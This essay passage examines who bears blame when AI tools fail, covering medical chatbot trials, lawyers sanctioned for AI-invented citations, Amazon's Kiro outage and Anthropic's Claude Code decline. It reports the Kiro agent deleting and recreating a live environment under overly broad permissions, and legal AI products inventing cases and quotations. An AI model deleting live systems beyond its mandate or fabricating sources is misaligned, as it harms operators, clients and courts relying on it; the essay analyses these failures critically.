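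The test with simulated patients was too easy, and it also mostly failed to show where people would struggle. The researchers plotted people's scores on each scenario against the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point rise in the simulation goes with a ten-point rise among people, and a slope of 0 would mean that simulated scores don't predict people's scores. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for disposition and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where there was no relationship. Simulated patients were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

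This is probably because the simulated patient works from the doctors' whole case history and restates it in simpler words, so it is unlikely to leave out the stiff neck or attribute the symptoms to stress.

Newer simulators try to fix this. *VeriSim* (2026) adds communication problems to its simulated patients, and human raters gave its conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. That is encouraging, but conversations that look realistic to raters can still fail to predict how often real people go wrong. Checking this requires running the same cases with both simulated patients and real people.

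### Old models and imaginary illness

All three models date from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using them would do better too. Their own results give some reason for doubt, since Llama 3 was nearly perfect at naming conditions when working alone, but its users did worse than the control group.

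Another fair objection is that the participants weren't ill. They earned £2.25 each and had nothing at stake. A real patient might try harder, and can answer a question about the pain by noticing where it hurts, whereas a participant has only the text. But real patients may also be frightened or exhausted, and they don't have a written list of their symptoms. These differences make the absolute percentages an unreliable guide to real life. They matter less for the comparison with the control group, who were imagining the same illnesses.

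The best evidence with real patients comes from a system designed to interview people. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried Google's AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.5 models, with 100 patients who had booked urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic in 2025. AMIE asks about the symptoms, chooses further questions to fill gaps in the history, and summarizes the history so that the patient can correct it before AMIE suggests possible diagnoses. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%.

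So an AI system can get the necessary facts from real patients if its developers build it to ask. But clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, the researchers excluded mental health complaints, and patients needed a computer to take part. A doctor watched every chat and corrected any errors with the patient afterward. Every patient then saw a clinician, so the study can't show what patients would have decided alone. It also had no control group.

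The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat on safety grounds. With 100 chats, the true rate of such stops could still plausibly be as high as about 3% (when an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a slightly lower count, 98 patients, and reports that the doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

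Other evidence about real patients is more limited. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. A specialized tool may therefore help where a general chatbot doesn't. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments and surveys on self-diagnosis with chatbots mostly measured what people intended to do, and rarely tracked whether they followed the advice or sought care.

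### ChatGPT Health and the dispute over test format

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its advice on how urgently people should seek care. They wrote the messages themselves and included all the clinical detail they thought necessary, so the errors can't be blamed on unskilled users.

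They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only the symptoms and history, and one that also gave measurements such as blood test results. They then varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when it should have sent them to the emergency department.

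The 52% figure, which news stories and later papers have widely repeated, rests on only two illnesses: an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In a separate check with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses, so 52% can't be the share of all emergencies that it misses.

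Some other errors are harder to explain away. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. Users could not guess that mentioning a normal blood test would remove the banner.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test itself produced part of the 52%. Ramaswamy's prompt told the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, to use only the information in the message and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team gave the same 60 vignettes to six leading models in four formats. On the four emergency vignettes, the models fell short of "go to the emergency department now" this often:

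| Message | Answer | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |

An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. These results suggest the opposite, and the researchers withdrew the claim. They attribute much of the 50% to scoring. Typically a model told the patient with suspected ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The graders, which were also language models, had to reduce this advice to one letter and often chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a small sample thought most of the responses were safe, and disagreed with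 the original study's assessment that the asthma patient needed the emergency department.

This is a good reason to stop quoting 52% as a fact about AI triage. It is a weaker defense of ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test. They also acknowledge that their experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it.

The advice to go to the hospital if a reading is high also contains an operator assumption, because it is safe only if the patient reads that far, takes the reading and acts on it. A doctor grading the text can judge whether the instruction is sensible, but learning how many patients would follow it requires testing with patients. People in the Oxford trial did not use about half of the correct suggestions, which suggests that many patients may not follow this one.

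### Whether newer models ask before advising

Doctors take a history rather than expecting patients to volunteer everything that matters, and a chatbot could do the same. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots do this. In July 2026 they sent four vague opening messages, with spelling mistakes, to models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question.

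One message said only that the writer was throwing up and that it was "maybe food poisning". All three models suggested home care and listed warning signs. None asked about long-term illness or regular medication, though later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. The models did better with "chest hurt", perhaps because it sounds alarming.

The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the questions most likely to change how urgent the case was before giving any advice. The number of conversations with premature advice fell from 9 to 0. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication straight away. With four cases and one run of each, this demonstration can't give reliable rates. Early advice also isn't always harmful, and the models usually corrected patients who announced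 a dangerous plan.

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a larger test by three of the same researchers, found a similar weakness. The researchers gave 11 models partial descriptions of symptoms and classified the main action each reply recommended. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so. The models had been instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented, and telling them to be action-oriented may have made them less likely to ask questions.

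*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that laypeople value a chatbot that asks for context first, even when this delays the answer by several turns, so developers can't easily argue that patients would find the questions annoying. A developer can add the instruction to ask for context once for all users. Otherwise, each patient would have to learn how to take a medical history. Calabresi's test assigns responsibility to whoever can avoid the harm most easily, which for this part of the problem is the developer.

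But asking clarifying questions may also lead people to check a chatbot's answers less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with a chatbot that either did or didn't ask such questions. When it asked, people felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. The decisions weren't medical, but patients might well react the same way. If so, a chatbot that interviews patients well would get more of the facts, but they would scrutinize its answers less.

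### What a test has to include before it says anything about the public

A company that says its chatbot helps the public decide when to see a doctor has to measure the decisions people make with it. The participants should resemble the people who will use the product, including those who read poorly or know little about health. They should use the version the company sells, for as many turns as they like. A randomly chosen control group should do whatever they would normally do without it. In the Oxford trial, participants using chatbots chose the right disposition, meaning the kind of care to seek, 43% of the time. Random guessing would give 20%, and only the comparison with the control group showed that the chatbots didn't help.

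The company should also run the model alone on the same cases and keep the transcripts. If people do badly, it can see whether the model lacked the facts, gave bad advice or gave good advice that people didn't use. Each of these problems needs a different fix. The test should cover many different emergencies, because 64 responses about two illnesses are weak evidence about a third. The company should report missed emergencies separately from needless hospital visits, since an average can hide the more dangerous error. If graders sort free text into categories, they should show how much the result depends on the format, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend.

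Exams and simulated patients can still screen out bad models before a trial recruits people. The next step is to have people work through imaginary cases, followed by tests with real patients under supervision, as in the AMIE study. Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the Oxford trial, says in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI systems need testing with "diverse, real users" just as new drugs need clinical trials.

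A company could run a trial of about nine weeks before each major release, though developers might object that trials are too slow for products that change every few months. Collecting the Oxford data took less than eight weeks, and paying the 1,298 participants cost about £2,900, but the results took 16 months to appear after the last participant finished. A Chinese trial registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared AI help with ordinary internet search. It enrolled 6,360 people and ran for about nine weeks in 2025.

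## Lawyers who filed invented citations

Blaming the user is unusually easy to defend when a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot made up. A lawyer can look up a case to check it, whereas a patient often can't tell whether a chatbot's medical advice is right. Lawyers also hold a license and owe the court a duty to check what they file.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and Avianca asked Judge P. Kevin Castel to dismiss the claim as too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience but said he had practiced only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a kind of "super search engine". He asked it to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the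 time limit on Mata's claim, then to "show me more cases", and it made up the cases. Schwartz couldn't practice in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel couldn't find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it, but he and LoDuca still sent the judge ChatGPT's excerpts. They didn't admit using ChatGPT until late May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he shouldn't be sanctioned.

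Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he could impose them only if he found bad faith, and he wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would not have been enough. He found bad faith because LoDuca had signed without checking anything and Schwartz had good reason to suspect that the cases didn't exist but avoided finding out. Both had also made misleading statements to the court. None of these grounds depended on how well Schwartz had written his prompts. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted early what they had done.

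### More than 2,300 decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

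Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October and found 885 for self-represented people and 587 for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives about the same split, 60% to 40%, for June. The entries for American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by October.

The number of cases worldwide now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than it listed for the fourth quarter.

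Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, carelessness only partly explains these failures, since better products prevented some of them without lawyers having to become more careful.

He also thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That is plausible given how many lawyers now use AI, but the database can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented quotations went unnoticed.

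### Why lawyers deserve the blame

In American federal courts, Rule 11 makes whoever presents a filing responsible for it. They certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports their arguments, or that they have a serious case for changing it. The duty is older than AI and applies whatever tool the lawyer used. It also protects clients, who usually can't check a brief themselves and rely on the lawyer to do it.

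In 2023, Schwartz could say he had never imagined that a chatbot would invent cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a February ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, Elrod (2026) wrote that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". The lawyer's brief in that case contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She blamed the errors on publicly available versions of the cases, so the judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations there. They fined her $2,500 and said they would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

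The Fifth Circuit had considered a rule requiring anyone who used AI to certify that a person had checked the text. It dropped the idea after commenters objected that lawyers already had to file accurate papers. Other courts have punished lawyers more severely. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a June 2026 ruling that Vaquill describes, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

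Checking whether a case exists is also quick. Anyone can paste a citation into the free lookup page on CourtListener, an online collection of court records run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, and see whether it leads to a real case. If each lookup takes a minute, a lawyer can check a brief with 20 citations in 20 minutes. A lawyer who doesn't check can lose the client's case and waste the time of the opposing side and the judge.

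But that check no longer catches many of the errors. Elrod observes that AI systems now often attribute false quotations or statements of law to real cases, and Hicks warns that the lookup page can't show whether a case supports the point. The lawyer has to read the decision itself. This takes longer, and people tend to check a machine less when it is usually right. But reading the cases they cite is ordinary work for lawyers. In *Fletcher*, searching each decision for the quoted words would have exposed the invented quotations.

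Lawyers can also pick up an invented case without meaning to use AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, a blog post by guestposter (2026), quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited a case that didn't exist. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. The prosecutor may not have chosen to use a chatbot, but would still have discovered the problem by trying to read the decision before citing it.

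### People without lawyers

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves. But they have no legal training, and Hicks notes that they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by free or low-cost AI tools.

These users could have identified an invented case with the same free lookup page, if they knew that chatbots make cases up and that the page exists. The other checks are harder. A real case may no longer be good law because a later court overturned it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, and the commercial ones come with paid research subscriptions. Judging whether a real case supports an argument takes some of the legal knowledge that the person went to the chatbot for, much as the patients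 in the Oxford trial needed medical knowledge to describe their symptoms well.

Courts often make some allowance for people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law (2026) reported in *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* that New York's state judges weren't imposing big fines on people without lawyers. Charlotin's entries for late May 2026 show many warnings and admonishments for self-represented people across the United States. But a federal court in Indiana imposed a $1,000 sanction on one of them, and a Florida appeals court barred another from filing anything more without a lawyer.

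Penalties are also a weaker deterrent here. A lawyer who has paid a fine will probably check the next brief, and colleagues will hear about it. Someone fighting an eviction may never go to court again, and the next tenant won't have heard about the fine. Changing the chatbot, or having courts check citations at filing, would prevent more of these errors.

### Research tools sold as free of invented cases

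Lawyers could reasonably expect fewer errors from a product built for legal research than from ChatGPT, and vendors encouraged them to. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". These products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents in a legal database and give them to a language model along with the user's question, so the model doesn't have to rely on information from its training.

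Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the vendors' claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test, so they couldn't later drop questions that gave inconvenient results. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two products from Thomson Reuters and the general-purpose model GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point.

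The legal products did better than GPT-4 but still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, for example, described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. It answered 42% of the questions accurately, while Lexis+ AI answered 65%.

An answer could cite a real case and still get the law wrong, so these figures don't mean that up to a third of the answers cited invented cases. LexisNexis might say that it promised only real, linked citations. Casetext's promise not to make up facts was much broader. But a lawyer who read either advertisement could easily have concluded that the answers needed little checking.

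That would have been a serious mistake. If a lawyer used ten answers in a brief, each with an independent 17% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one hallucination would be 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. The hallucination rate in everyday work may have been lower, since the researchers designed their questions partly to expose weaknesses.

This test used products from 2024, so its percentages are out of date. Hicks describes a newer test of AI-written briefs, run by Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to concede, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. These errors are harder to spot than an invented citation, and catching a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client's case.

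Errors from AI products sold to lawyers have also reached the courts. Vaquill found that the database named a tool for only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, and that roughly 30 to 40 of those 117 named one of these products. These counts can't show which tools are most reliable, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each one.

### Whether the vendor shares the blame

One of the lawyers who relied on a specialist product had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, examined briefs he had filed for a man appealing his prison sentence. The judges became suspicious when they saw that one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel now belongs to Thomson Reuters, which also owns Westlaw. A member of the lawyer's staff had used CoCounsel to write a first draft, which the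 lawyer then worked on for six hours. The cited cases were real, but three quotations were invented, and the briefs misrepresented the court's decisions in two cases.

He told the judges that he wasn't familiar with the program. They replied that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues. The study had shown that vendors overstated their products' reliability, but the judges treated it as a warning the lawyer should have heeded. They removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

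The judges were right that he should have checked the quotations. But he was a practicing lawyer who had bought a product designed for lawyers, so the vendor can't fairly say he was the wrong customer. That makes the second of the four questions, whether the vendor offered the product to this kind of user, more awkward for the vendor than it was in *Mata*.

In *Mata*, *Fletcher* and *Farris*, the judges assigned no responsibility to the software's vendor. That doesn't clear the vendors, because these proceedings were about what lawyers owe the court, and no vendor was on trial. A court can hold a lawyer fully to that duty while leaving open whether the vendor misled its customers or should pay for part of the harm.

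A German court held a company responsible for its AI system's false answer, though in a different kind of case. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes a September ruling in which the Regional Court of Aachen ordered Google to stop spreading AI answers that linked a doctor to a serious criminal allegation. The facts were about another man. Google couldn't have blamed the doctor's prompting, because other people had done the searching. A lawyer who files an invented case, by contrast, has had a chance to stop the error.

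The fourth question is who could have prevented the failure most easily. For invented cases, there is a strong argument that it was the vendor. Free Law Project already offers developers software that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. A vendor could run such a check on every answer before a customer sees it, and could also search the cited decision for any passage the answer quotes. Software is less reliable at judging whether a real case supports an argument, so lawyers are still best placed to catch those errors.

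## Two company inquiries: Amazon's Kiro outage and the decline of Claude Code

When an AI tool fails, its developer usually has the best evidence of the cause, since it holds the source code, logs and settings. But it also sells the tool, so it has a reason to prefer some explanations to others. In early 2026, Amazon and Anthropic each published an account of trouble with their own coding agents. Amazon blamed user error, while Anthropic blamed three changes it had made to its product.

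### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026 in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter said that it lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live setup the service ran on.

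Amazon answered with a blog post that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role, which is a set of permissions, had been set up incorrectly, and that the same could happen with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

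In both accounts, an engineer was using Kiro, the engineer's permissions were too broad, and a service went down. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and in its post it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

The sharpest factual dispute is about a second event. Amazon employees told Rosner-Uddin that an AI tool had been at the center of another, earlier disruption, and three of them named Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon at first seemed to accept this, telling the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second event hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its blog post, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. So Amazon denies only that the second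 event affected AWS.

### Whether a person could have done the same

There is a good case for Amazon's explanation. Software for managing cloud systems can delete and rebuild whole environments, and a script or a tired engineer with the same permissions could have destroyed this one. Engineers have long tried to give every person and program only the permissions they need. If Amazon had done that here, the deletion would have failed no matter who or what attempted it.

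But Amazon's argument shows only that a person could have caused the outage, and the risk also depends on how often that would happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers with this role wrongly delete a live environment once in 100,000 tasks and an agent does so once in 5,000. At 10,000 tasks a year, the engineers would cause one outage a decade and the agent would cause two a year. In both cases the same thing could happen with any tool, but a company might reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second. Permissions that are safe for a careful engineer may therefore not be safe for an agent.

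Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim matters most, but the company didn't publish any rates to support it. Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. If so, nobody had decided separately what an agent should be allowed to do.

It's also unclear who the "user" in "user error" was. If an administrator set up the role badly, the engineer running Kiro may not have known how much it allowed. "Broader than expected" suggests that the role's permissions surprised somebody. In Reason's terms, a badly configured role is a latent condition. Amazon also didn't say whether Kiro asked before deleting the environment or, if it did, what the engineer saw. Without those details, nobody outside the company can judge whether a competent engineer would have stopped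 the deletion.

Amazon's remedy fits a fault in the system better than one person's lack of skill. It introduced "numerous safeguards", including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, so a second person must now agree before anyone can access live systems. Rosner-Uddin reported that engineers normally needed a second person's approval for changes, but the engineers in these two cases didn't need it. Training addresses skill, but mandatory review also protects the service when a skilled engineer makes a mistake.

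Peer review also relies on a skilled operator, because the reviewer has to notice what the first person missed. If each misses one dangerous change in ten, and they err independently, both will miss one in a hundred. They will miss more if the reviewer trusts the agent for the same reasons the engineer did. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, points out in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that these reviews need experienced people, while Amazon has been laying off thousands of employees and pressing the rest to use AI. According to Rosner-Uddin, the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. A company that sets such a target can't treat its engineers' use of the agent as purely their own choice.

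Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so its diagnosis of the outage also matters to them. Customers who accept the diagnosis will check whether their engineers' access roles are set up correctly, while those who think the agent is more likely than an engineer to delete things will give it a narrower role than any engineer has. The narrower role is safer and has few drawbacks.

### Amazon's second rebuttal

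*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had linked a pattern of incidents to "GenAI-assisted changes", and that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the contributing factors listed in a briefing note included a new use of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

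On March 11 Amazon published its second correction of the Financial Times in three weeks. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It blamed the one incident involving AI tools on an engineering team's error and on systems that let the error spread, and said the cause was "unrelated to AI". In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI, and said the newspaper had already corrected some of its first claims.

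Calling the cause unrelated to AI is a stretch, because the engineer was acting on an AI tool's wrong advice. In Amazon's defense, an engineer who read the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake. But someone who opens the page can see when it was last edited and what else is on it, and a tool that summarizes the page may leave that out. Amazon didn't say whether the tool had shown the engineer its source.

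If the reports describe the briefing note accurately, it makes blaming the engineer harder to justify. A company can expect its staff to follow established safeguards, but the note suggests that Amazon hadn't finished establishing them. However, the note concerned a pattern of incidents over several months, and it doesn't show that AI caused the other outages that week.

### Three changes to Claude Code

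Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Programmers type requests into a terminal window, and it reads, edits and runs their code. In March 2026, many of them began complaining that it had become careless and forgetful. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the decline to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Effect that Anthropic measured |
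|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | "Slightly lower intelligence" on most tasks; no figure |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted from some sessions | March 26 to April 10 | No figure |
| New limits on the length of Claude's messages | April 16 to April 20 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The first change reduced how long the model reasoned before acting. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a customer's allowance. At the high setting, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company therefore made medium the default, a decision it later called "the wrong tradeoff".

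The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that at each step the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic also temporarily stores a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. When a user has been away for more than an hour, that copy is gone and the model has to process the whole conversation again. To reduce the cost of resuming, Anthropic decided to remove the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of the bug, the software kept removing it on every later turn and left only the latest piece, so Claude had less and less record of why it had done things. The repeated deletions also made the stored copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits early.

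For the third change, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the hidden text it sends along with whatever the user types. The instruction was to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. In a broader set of tests after the release, both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7 did 3% worse on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

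The 3% drop is the only figure Anthropic gives for lost quality, so it's hard to say how bad the decline was. Outside measurements don't make this clear either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites a security company's claim that code quality fell 47%, but doesn't explain how the company measured it. The article also reports tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks. The much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so these tests show hardly any decline.

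### Why users couldn't find the cause

Anthropic had announced the first change in a message inside the program, and anyone using Claude Code in a terminal could undo it by setting the effort back to high. But most people kept the medium default, even after Anthropic added more notices. One programmer, replying to a post by bcherny on the forum Hacker News, hadn't known about the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and reckoned they had lost perhaps a day of work. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported in mid-April that Pro customers using Claude's desktop app or Cowork, a related agent, couldn't change the default.

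The bug was much harder to identify. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the public list of updates to Claude Code, mentions neither the deletion of old reasoning on March 26 nor the April 10 fix. The April 1 entry records that Claude Code would stop showing summaries of the model's reasoning by default, which removed one place where an experienced user might have noticed something odd.

Some sensible tests would have misled users about the cause. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it lasted until the user closed them. Someone who abandoned a bad session, opened a new one and rewrote the prompt would have got better results, and could easily have blamed the first prompt. Raising the effort setting to its maximum wouldn't have restored the deleted reasoning. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, reported that he had tried the maximum setting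 and that Claude Code was still "extremely sloppy".

Working this way wasn't unusual either. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spent more time in old sessions than new ones.

The third change was probably too small for any one person to detect. Suppose the 3% drop meant that Claude completed 77% of tasks instead of 80%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a user would have needed to record about 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 during the four days the instruction was in place.

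Even Anthropic, with the source code and usage data, took more than a week to find the cause of the bug. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. Many employees used a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff who tried to reproduce it. The three changes also affected different customers at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. If Anthropic needed that long, it would be unreasonable to expect its customers to work out the cause.

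### What Anthropic told its customers

Nolan wrote in April that Anthropic had at first implied that "users were largely to blame". Many customers said the company had gaslit them. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at the AI company Sully.ai, accused both the Claude Code team and Claude's enthusiasts of gaslighting, and said people made you "start questioning the quality of your own work". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) also says users assumed the problem was their own. These are serious complaints, but the dated statements from Anthropic's staff are milder than the complaints suggest.

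On March 6, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, posted that users could change the effort setting at any time. Almost six weeks later, Axios asked Anthropic about the complaints for its article *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), and Anthropic pointed to that post.

On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. She argued that the agent had stopped reading enough of the code before changing it and that nobody could trust it with complex engineering. Cherny replied on April 6. He thanked her for the analysis but disputed her main conclusion, saying that Claude Code now hid the model's reasoning and that this had probably misled her. He also mentioned the lower default and explained how to raise it. He didn't mention the bug, which was still active.

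About five hours later, Cherny answered another user whose sessions had gone wrong. He wrote that the company's data showed high effort on every request, "so this isn't the effort default". He suspected adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how much to reason at each step. Claude hadn't reasoned at all in the steps where it made things up. So within a day Anthropic had evidence that the effort default didn't explain every complaint, and Cherny said so publicly, though in a forum thread that most customers would never read.

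According to VentureBeat, Cherny answered "This is false" to claims that Anthropic had secretly weakened the product. On April 11 his colleague Thariq Shihipar said that the company didn't degrade its models to cope with demand and had found no evidence for the strongest claims.

Anthropic's staff therefore told customers that a setting explained part of the problem and that they could change it. In the statements quoted by Axios, VentureBeat and Nolan, no one from Anthropic tells customers that their prompts were bad, and Nolan doesn't quote any statement that blames users. There is little evidence that Anthropic blamed its customers' lack of skill, and the harsher remarks may have come from other users. But the company can fairly be criticized for offering the setting as an explanation before it had ruled out a fault of its own.

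Anthropic did have reasons for doubt, because some of the public evidence was poor. One widely shared post said that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test of how often models make things up. But the earlier run used six tasks and the later one 30, and Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, found that the score on the six shared tasks dropped by only about two points. Axios also mentions habituation, in which people get used to a tool that once seemed magical and begin to notice its flaws. Anthropic had recently gained many new users, some of whom were probably still learning. Those explanations don't fit Laurenzo very well, since she was an expert comparing months of her own logs.

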